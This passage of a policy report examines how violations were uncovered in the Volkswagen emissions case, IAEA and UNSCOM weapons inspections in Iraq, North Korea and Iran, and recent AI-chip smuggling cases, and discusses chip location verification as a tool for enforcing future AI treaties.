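None of these findings shows what share of accusations turn out to be true. That share would be hard to calculate because regulators never investigate many of the accused companies, and it would be wrong to count all of those as false alarms or all as undetected frauds. Share prices are poor evidence of fraud, because a price can stay low for other reasons. It is safest to treat a short seller's report as a useful lead, but not as proof by itself.

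The Luckin report was much easier to check than a claim that an unnamed employee had seen a second set of accounts, which readers would have had to take on the short seller's word. It described a method that anyone with enough money and a phone could repeat. Like the syringe in the BALCO case, the report was useful evidence whether or not the person who supplied it was honest.

### Volkswagen: a car that recognised the test

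The Volkswagen case shows how much a technical test can achieve without an informant. American regulators approve a new car after a laboratory test on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver follows a published pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The test is precise and repeatable, which also makes it easy to recognise. Volkswagen's software detected tests from signs such as the known sequence of speeds and a steering wheel that nobody turned. It then switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road, it let the car emit far more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to asthma and other diseases. The legal term for such software is "defeat device".

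Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars with this software in the United States in model years 2009 to 2016, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research group. Besides the approval test, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required carmakers to test some cars already on the road, and it tested a few dozen vehicles a year itself. Neither set of tests showed a problem with the Volkswagens.

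Earlier studies had suggested that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and more in Europe than in the United States. The ICCT wanted to learn how carmakers met the stricter American limits, so that European drivers could benefit, according to the Bloomberg Businessweek article *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?*. It was not looking for cheating. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the research team at West Virginia University, similarly says the aim was to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and the ICCT awarded it about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

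Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars in spring 2013. They connected a portable analyser to each car's exhaust pipe and drove it on set routes in California with varied traffic and terrain. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

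The researchers could rule out some innocent explanations. The two Volkswagens also went through the official test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator. They met the limit there, so their emissions controls were not simply broken. The third car, a BMW, mostly kept within the limit on the road, so a faulty analyser or unfairly hard routes were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high road readings. The combined results were more revealing than the road readings alone because they showed that the Volkswagens could control their emissions and did so in the laboratory.

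### From the readings to a confession

Even so, the measurements did not prove fraud, because emissions controls may work badly in hot weather or on steep hills as a result of poor engineering. The team submitted its final report in May 2014. When California and the EPA asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It announced a voluntary recall in December. CARB then tested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much.

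Unlike the university, the regulators could keep new models off the US market, and they refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the readings. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to CARB that the cars had a defeat device, and the EPA made this public two weeks later. Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* notes that Volkswagen faced a recall of 11 million cars worldwide and that its chief executive resigned within days.

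Insiders therefore contributed only at the end, when the company could not sell its new cars without admitting what it had done. Their admission explained what the software did and showed that the excess emissions were deliberate, which 16 months of correspondence about faults had failed to establish. Engineers must have written, tuned and updated the software over several model years, but as far as is publicly known none of them reported it to American regulators during that time. A secret does not necessarily leak because many people share it, and this one came out only after a measurement and a threat to the company's sales.

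The regulators could probably have proved the violation without a confession, by comparing more cars' emissions on rollers and on the road or by having experts examine the software. That would have taken longer, and Volkswagen could have disputed the results more easily.

Volkswagen cheated the official emissions test for years because its engineers knew exactly how it would be run, but they had not prepared for a portable analyser on an ordinary road.

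The road test would lose much of this advantage if regulators always used the same equipment on the same routes, because engineers could write software to recognise that test too. On 25 September 2015, a week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices.

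## Weapons inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

California's regulators could keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market until the company explained its exhaust readings. Arms treaty inspectors rarely have such power over a government, and the local police work for the government under inspection.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. Iraq, North Korea and Iran all joined the treaty but hid nuclear work from the agency.

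### Iraq's bomb programme

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Thorne, who later led one of the agency's teams in Iraq, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the declared areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings, Iraqi scientists were developing machines to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors did not enter those buildings because they checked only declared nuclear material. Davis and Kay point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the IAEA had the authority to call for a special inspection. But it had never done so, and no member of the treaty had asked for one in Iraq or offered evidence that would justify it.

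After Iraq's defeat, UN Security Council resolution 687 required it to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors oversee their destruction. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the rest. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons.

The first team arrived in May. At Tuwaitha it found signs that someone had wrecked some buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide the evidence. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the buildings had needed far more electricity than a transformer factory would. While the team was in Iraq, an Iraqi who said he was an electrical engineer fled abroad and described a huge project to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation.

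In this method, a machine called a calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms, the kind a bomb needs, more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different places. The United States used calutrons during the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient, and Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive them. When veterans of the American project looked at the photographs from Tarmiya, calutrons offered an explanation for the site's electricity supply.

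Reconnaissance images also showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left. These were calutron magnets. On 23 June 1991 inspectors tried to enter the military base where the equipment had gone. The Iraqis kept them out for three days, by which time the base was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived without warning at another base, near Fallujah. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove round the base and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men shot at the photographers, then stopped and searched them, but the photographers kept the film.

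On 7 July, with the Security Council threatening further measures, Iraq declared its enrichment programmes and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Eight calutrons were running at Tarmiya when the war began, in a hall designed for 70. At full capacity the plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

Technical tests supported the defector's account. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002), by the head of the laboratory that analyses inspectors' samples, reports that dust wiped from equipment contained uranium that matched none of the declared material. Some of it contained so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. The article credits inspections and analyses with bringing about Iraq's disclosure, while Thorne, and Davis and Kay, give more of the credit to the photographs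 and the pressure that followed them. The dust would probably have revealed the programme eventually, but the inspectors needed the engineer's account and the satellite images to know which trucks to chase.

Iraq still denied that it was designing a bomb. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), a recent defector told the allies which room of which Baghdad office building held the records. In September inspectors searched two buildings in the city at dawn and found reports on the design of a nuclear weapon, along with payrolls and purchasing records. Iraqi forces then held the team in a car park for four days. The inspectors read documents to headquarters over the phone until both sides agreed to copy the papers. In October Iraq admitted to research on a weapon.

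### The growth medium and the general who left

UN records show that Iraq admitted its biological weapons programme five weeks before Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. His defection is usually credited with bringing the programme to light.

Until then Iraq had said that ten people had done a little defensive research. UNSCOM doubted this because Iraq had bought so much growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. In April 1995 the United Nations (1995) reported that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year, but that a state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988 alone. That was about 195 years' supply of a product guaranteed for four or five years. Hospitals buy it in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening,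 but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq's explanation was that the purchase had been a one-off mistake and that the missing medium had gone to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it after the war. No medium had gone to regions without riots, and Iraq had not tried to resupply the hospitals, although it had plenty left. Officials produced delivery documents and later admitted to having "recreated" them. (Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who ran the biological monitoring, gives slightly different totals, of 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*.)

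This was closer to an audit than to a laboratory test. It depended on sellers' records from outside Iraq, which Iraq could not forge as it could its own hospital paperwork. In December 1994 UNSCOM had asked several governments what their companies had sold. According to the news agency JTA, Israel supplied copies of documents on the sale of ten tons by a British firm.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them into weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to UNSCOM's investigations and "irrefutable evidence". Iraq could no longer credibly maintain its earlier denial because of the growth medium. Sanctions also gave Iraq a reason to admit the work. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that in May Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, had offered to address the biological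 question if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good.

On 4 August Iraq handed over what it called a full account, which still did not mention weapons. Kamel left Baghdad three days later. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the account and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August an Iraqi general sent UNSCOM's chairman to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. Boxes in a locked chicken house there held more than half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear programme. Iraq said that Kamel had hidden everything from the rest of the leadership. This became harder to believe when officials admitted that a "high authority" had ordered the documents collected in 1991.

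Iraq made its largest disclosures before Kamel spoke to the inspectors, apparently because it expected him to reveal the same information. The chairman met Kamel afterwards, while travelling home through Jordan.

His departure revealed how much the inspectors had missed. In June UNSCOM had reported that it had achieved most of what was required on chemical weapons and missiles. The documents from the farm showed that Iraq had made the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale until December 1990. Iraq had claimed that it made VX only in a laboratory, and only until 1988. It had also declared 89 missiles destroyed when the true number was 83, to hide undeclared tests and its own production of rocket engines. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which passed on UNSCOM's final assessments, acknowledges that Iraq had substantially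 misled the inspectors for four years. The earlier conclusions had generally relied on Iraq's own declarations, though for growth medium the inspectors could check these against the sellers' figures.

Instruments did better at sites the inspectors already knew. In 1995 cameras showed Iraqis still making parts on machines that UNSCOM had ordered them to stop using, and Iraq then let inspectors destroy the machines. The chemical monitoring team noticed that someone had moved tagged equipment. Kraatz-Wadsack credits the biological monitoring of 1995 to 1998 with deterring Iraq from resuming prohibited biological work, since nobody has found evidence of such work in those years. Iraq may also have had other reasons to stop, and Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began.

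### North Korea: plutonium that did not fit its history

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but IAEA inspections under the treaty began only in May 1992. The government declared about 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), this was too little for a crude bomb.

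A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. To extract it, technicians dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. This process, called reprocessing, leaves radioactive waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more its mix of plutonium isotopes changes. Plutonium and waste from the same batch should therefore match each other and the operator's account of how long the fuel was in the reactor.

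Analysts can also tell when plutonium was last purified by measuring the americium in it. One plutonium isotope steadily decays into this element, and reprocessing removes what has built up, so the amount present shows the time since purification. Samples from a single operation in 1990 should all show the same age.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and by July their results did not match North Korea's account. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) lists two kinds of mismatch. The plutonium did not fit the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and the waste did not fit each other. The agency concluded that North Korea had carried out several operations, and so had more plutonium than it had declared.

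This is the report's clearest case of a technical test giving the first lead against a state. Foreign intelligence agencies were already watching the site, but the IAEA began to press North Korea because of a laboratory result, and no insider was involved. The test worked partly because North Korea had given a precise account. If it had declared only that it possessed some plutonium, inspectors would have had much less to check the samples against.

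But the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams, which would suggest an experiment, or kilograms, which could be enough for a bomb. To find out, inspectors wanted to examine two places they believed held nuclear waste. They had briefly visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level.

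North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt, and that it could not ignore the information once its own samples had raised doubts. In February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. Laboratory tests had shown that North Korea had lied within about two months of the start of these inspections, but nine months later inspectors still could not enter the building that might have shown the extent of the lie.

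### Iran: an exile group and a cotton cloth

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. According to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), the revelations set off one of the most intensive series of inspections in the IAEA's history.

Sources disagree about where the group got its information. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence had passed it on. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) argues that the group was not the first to know about the sites. It cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported that American agencies had suspected both sites for about a year, based on images and purchasing data, and had given the IAEA the sites' exact coordinates in mid-2002.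 The group got the purpose of one site wrong, which suggests that it lacked a source inside the project.

American intelligence may have had its own insider, Urs Tinner, a member of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology. An earlier post on Arms Control Wonk (2006) cites Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, which describes how American intelligence recruited him. If so, the discovery drew on an insider's information, satellite images and purchasing records. The press conference made it difficult to deal with the matter quietly.

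The disclosure did not by itself prove that Iran had broken its agreement. The NPT allows members to enrich uranium, and at the time Iran did not have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors saw Natanz in February 2003 and found a much more advanced project than they would expect from a country that said it had never tested a centrifuge with uranium. An IAEA source told the environmental group Bellona that the agency had concluded Iran must already have run such a test somewhere, and an exile group named a supposed watch factory as the site. Any such test would have been a violation, because Iran had not declared the material.

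The factory belonged to Kalaye Electric. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples there, and by the time it agreed, in August 2003, workers had refitted the building. The inspectors still took swipe samples. To do this, inspectors wipe a surface with a cotton cloth 10 centimetres square, and a laboratory searches the dust for uranium particles and compares the amounts of uranium-235 and uranium-238 in each. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across can be large enough for this test. To guard against contamination, the IAEA prepares its cloths in a clean room, takes several samples at each spot and sends the laboratories unmarked control samples among the real ones.

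Samples from Kalaye and Natanz contained enriched uranium. Iran had said that it developed its centrifuges without outside help and had never tested them. It now said that the contamination came from imported parts, and in October it admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye. Later analysis largely supported the explanation about imported parts for the most highly enriched particles, so the samples did not show that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium. They did force Iran to give up both of its earlier claims, and the IAEA found that Iran had breached its agreement.

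### Curveball: an informant nobody tested

In February 2003, as those inspections in Iran were beginning, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, this claim came mainly from an informant code-named Curveball. He was an Iraqi living in Germany, and the Americans received his statements through German intelligence.

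The informant code-named Curveball had made up the mobile laboratories he described. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found no mobile laboratories and no stocks of biological agents. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission on the intelligence failure, found that Curveball had been the central basis for prewar American assessments of Iraq's biological weapons.

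His story survived partly because the American military intelligence service that passed on his reports did not try to check whether he was credible. Analysts also discounted early warnings about him, which seemed to concern unstable behaviour more than truthfulness. The commission criticised analysts for believing what fitted their theories. Iraq had hidden a real biological programme for four years, so a new secret one was easy to believe in.

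Some officials did object. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that an officer warned CIA deputy director John McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator. McLaughlin reportedly replied, "Oh, my! I hope that's not true." Another officer said that he warned CIA director George Tenet around midnight before Powell's speech, and that Tenet answered that he was "exhausted". McLaughlin and Tenet told the commission that they did not recall such warnings. James Pavitt, who headed the CIA's human intelligence operations, knew of problems with handling Curveball but did not know that he was the main source for the biological assessments.

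Curveball's account also appeared to have passed a technical test. In a December 2002 message published by the Federation of American Scientists, McLaughlin's assistant wrote that American contractors had confirmed and replicated Curveball's design, adding "(it works)". Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, investigated and concluded that nobody had built anything. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) quotes his finding that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. Even a working replica would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible, and a competent liar could have invented a workable design.

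McLaren had faced a similar problem with Rodchenkov and looked for scratches and salt that would be there only if his story was true. A mobile laboratory is much harder to check for, because if inspectors find an empty yard, the truck may have moved. Iraq could not disprove the claim. It had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, in breach of resolution 687, and had not produced records that would let inspectors confirm what was gone. UN inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, so they had less than four months to settle the question.

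Curveball and the engineer who described the calutrons both told intelligence officers about secret factories that the experts had not seen. The engineer's story led inspectors to magnets, trucks and dust within weeks, but after years of Curveball's claims, nobody had found any object that his story predicted.

### What inspectors cannot do

The IAEA's agreement with North Korea allowed special inspections, but the agency had to obtain access to new locations "in agreement with" North Korea. If the two disagreed, the agency's board could call on North Korea to act and then report the country to the Security Council, but the agency could not enter by force, as police with a warrant can.

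Resolution 687 gave inspectors in Iraq much stronger rights. In theory they could enter any facility and stop all movement in or out. But they had no armed escort, and as Davis and Kay describe it, access depended on constant negotiation and on risks taken at crucial moments. The Security Council, which controlled Iraq's oil sales and could threaten harsher measures, eventually made Iraq yield. Few governments would accept such terms in a treaty they were free to refuse.

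Inspectors also cannot compel anyone to talk. Marion Jones risked prosecution for lying to federal agents, whereas Iraqi scientists risked punishment for telling inspectors the truth. According to Iraq, Kamel had ordered technical staff not to disclose information. Inspectors cannot protect a witness who stays in the country either. The nuclear defectors of 1991 fled to allied intelligence agencies, which could resettle them. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

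Challenge inspections are one partial substitute for a search warrant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether declared or not. The accused state may not refuse, and the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then find other ways to satisfy the inspectors.

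In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them past the perimeter. Iraq needed only three days to empty a military base in June 1991. The convention therefore lets inspectors watch the exits and photograph vehicles that leave, as inspectors in Iraq did at Fallujah from a water tower and a car. Chemical residues are also harder to remove than crates of equipment.

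No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that did so would have to reveal some of what it knew, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a request in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody has seen how well it works against a state that resists.

The other substitute, which some proposals for AI treaties also include, is for governments to share intelligence with inspectors. Before 1991, the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. In Iraq, tips from agents and overhead images gave inspectors most of their targets. Sharing has limits because agencies protect their sources. The Americans would not say how they knew about Natanz, and for years the NCRI received the credit for revealing the site.

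Shared intelligence also exposes inspectors to false information from informants like Curveball, and to the accusation that they work for the accused state's enemies. In 1993, North Korea accused IAEA officials of joining a hostile plot. The IAEA could answer that its doubts had begun with samples North Korea had handed over. It could not have given that answer if its only evidence had been a foreign agency's claim about the underground level.

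## Smuggled AI chips: how violations of export controls have been found

Inspectors in Iraq learned from foreign sellers' records that 17 tonnes of growth medium were missing. Investigators have recently looked for missing AI chips in a similar way. No treaty limits AI hardware yet, but the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and its attempts to enforce those rules are the closest thing to a record of enforcing such a treaty.

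Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send these chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong. The rule also covers resale from third countries, so a Malaysian company that buys the chips legally needs a licence to pass them on to a Chinese customer. The United States tightened the rules in October 2023 and has changed them several times since, sometimes loosening them. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the department now plans to require licences for shipments to five more countries.

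These rules govern sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they assume someone can check where a chip goes after the sale and who uses it, but provide no way to do this. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia and server makers are liable for a reseller's violation only if they had "knowledge" of it, though they must ask questions when they see warning signs.

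### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing capacity. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The figure combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. The researchers lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells, then adds an allowance for sales that reporters could not see, which gave about 700,000.

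For the first estimate, the researchers had to assume what share of smuggling comes to light. They chose 25% as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the estimate isn't evidence of how good investigators are at catching smugglers. As a rough check, if the grey-market estimate of 700,000 is right, the public allegations cover about 40% of the total. But that estimate ranges from 230,000 to 2.3 million, so the true share could be anywhere from an eighth to nearly all.

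The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000 (CNAS, 2025). It based the estimate partly on 132 listings for banned chips that it found on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI took much of its grey-market method from this work, so the two estimates are not independent.

Customs statistics provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and these figures don't identify a smuggler, but the gap is large and fits the smuggling route that prosecutors describe.

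Two companies account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total: the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case and a Singapore firm called Megaspeed.

### Supermicro and the dummy servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, pretended to be the final user, and sent many of them on to China. Sun pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its customer*).

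The source of the first lead is not public. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the agencies that investigated but does not explain what first made them suspicious. The earliest doubts on record came from Supermicro's compliance staff. As the buyer's orders grew, the staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. It is not known whether anyone on the compliance staff went to the government.

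Journalists may also have helped expose violations. In written testimony to a congressional committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which reported that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Prosecutors describe a similar trick in August 2025, when the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for a Supermicro audit. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas, and surveillance cameras filmed them.

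The audits were a weak test, because the people under inspection knew when auditors would come and roughly what they would look at. But cheating them took a warehouse, thousands of fake machines and a film's worth of evidence. A company that still had the real servers would have no use for replicas, so the staging is strong evidence against whoever arranged it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works, look for tampered stickers and verify the identity of the staff who meet them. (One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.)

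### Megaspeed: a gap between two counts

Megaspeed, a cloud company, received Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The gap of 50,000 could have innocent explanations, such as equipment in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

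Nobody has said publicly that this count opened the case. The American inquiry began earlier, in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a long timeline based on press reports and official statements, contains no explanation of what prompted it. Singapore's police and customs service began investigating in February 2025. No other country had asked them to, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore's lead could still have come from a tip, a customs check or a company's records.

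Officials from both countries checked Megaspeed in person in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month. In August Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce Department agents on the case, writing that a senior official had given permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays New York Times reporting. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

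The two departments did not publish an account of the investigation until 16 November 2026, after the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had become a scandal. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist a week later. Prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December.

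The case also shows that enforcement depends on local law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its investigators needed a domestic offence and looked into false declarations in the purchase of servers. By mid-November they had found no offence but were still investigating. They asked the United States for help in September 2025 and say they received little. The Americans may have been protecting a source or a criminal case, but their reluctance still slowed the only authority with police powers where Megaspeed was based.

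### Smaller cases

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips under false shipping papers. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* also describes related charges against two other men. One allegedly had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the other allegedly discussed what story to tell after federal officers detained a shipment. Investigators found more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The department does not say whether officers already knew about the scheme when they stopped the shipment, so the first lead could have been a border check, as in the Festina case, or something earlier.

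In another case, the public record does show how doubts arose. In October 2023 a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. In January 2024 he asked the seller to add two more people to an email thread. The seller noticed that one of them had a company based in China, and that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip maker then tried and failed to confirm that the Thai customer was the real user, and the sale fell through.

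Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026, drawing on their text messages. One had reassured another, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence". The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* does not state whether either company reported the order to the authorities. Ordinary customer checks had stopped the sale before any servers left, partly because the buyer was careless. The buyer in the Supermicro case got much further with false paperwork and help from inside the seller.

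Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers that allegedly left with forged data-centre inspection records. Customs stopped 56, and 74 reached China. Published accounts do not make clear whether the customs seizure started the investigation or followed from it. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". Employees of chip and server companies are well placed to notice a suspicious order, but in this case and the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse some of them of arranging the sales.

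### Chips that can prove where they are

*5G CATS* (2026) reviews several American cases, including the arrest of a California server dealer in October 2026 over more than $300 million of equipment. In each case, investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the route months or years later, and the chips themselves gave no signal. Stressing this gap helps the paper's case for the tracking technology it proposes, but the cases above fit its description.

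The leading technical proposal is to verify a chip's location by its response time. Each advanced chip holds a unique secret key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip uses its key to respond, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China.

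Researchers have built a rough version of location verification for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is small compared with chip makers' profits. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such a feature, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. It describes the software as opt-in, which is a serious limitation because smugglers are unlikely to opt in. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

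Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge several weaknesses. Smugglers could delay a chip's answer to hide where it is, although this can't make it look closer. Faster private cables could make it look closer if the server's operators judge distance by ordinary internet speeds. The operators can reduce this problem by assuming the fastest possible signal, but they then need a server fairly near every data centre. An adversary could also take over one of the servers. Most importantly, a chip can answer only when it is switched on and connected, so the method can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse.

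The dummy servers in the Supermicro case would have failed a test that requires working chips to respond using a secret key, because a replica with a copied sticker has no such key. But the servers were supposedly in boxes in a warehouse, so the buyer could have explained the failure by saying that it had not installed them yet.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another test that would cover chips in boxes. The Commerce Department would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or similar office. Data centres already swap out failed chips, so the burden would be small. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, ten requests would have had a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. Because the chips would be picked at random, the draws would be nearly independent, unlike Armstrong's drug tests. The method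 would need a register of chip owners, which does not exist, and staff who can spot a counterfeit. The Commerce Department's enforcement budget is already stretched.

### What a small and partly secret record can show

No known case began with location verification or any other signal from a chip. This is weak evidence against such tools, because hardly any exported chips had them at the time. We also can't tell whether informants or journalists started most cases, because the first leads in the largest cases are not public. Prosecutors have good reasons to keep those leads secret, since naming an informant could endanger the person and warn other smugglers.

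The public record is clearer about the evidence for violations than about how they were first found. The American indictments rely mainly on messages, payments, false leases and camera footage, and investigators obtained at least some of this evidence with legal powers that a foreign inspectorate would not have. Most of these allegations have not gone to trial, though Hsu, his company and Sun have admitted guilt.

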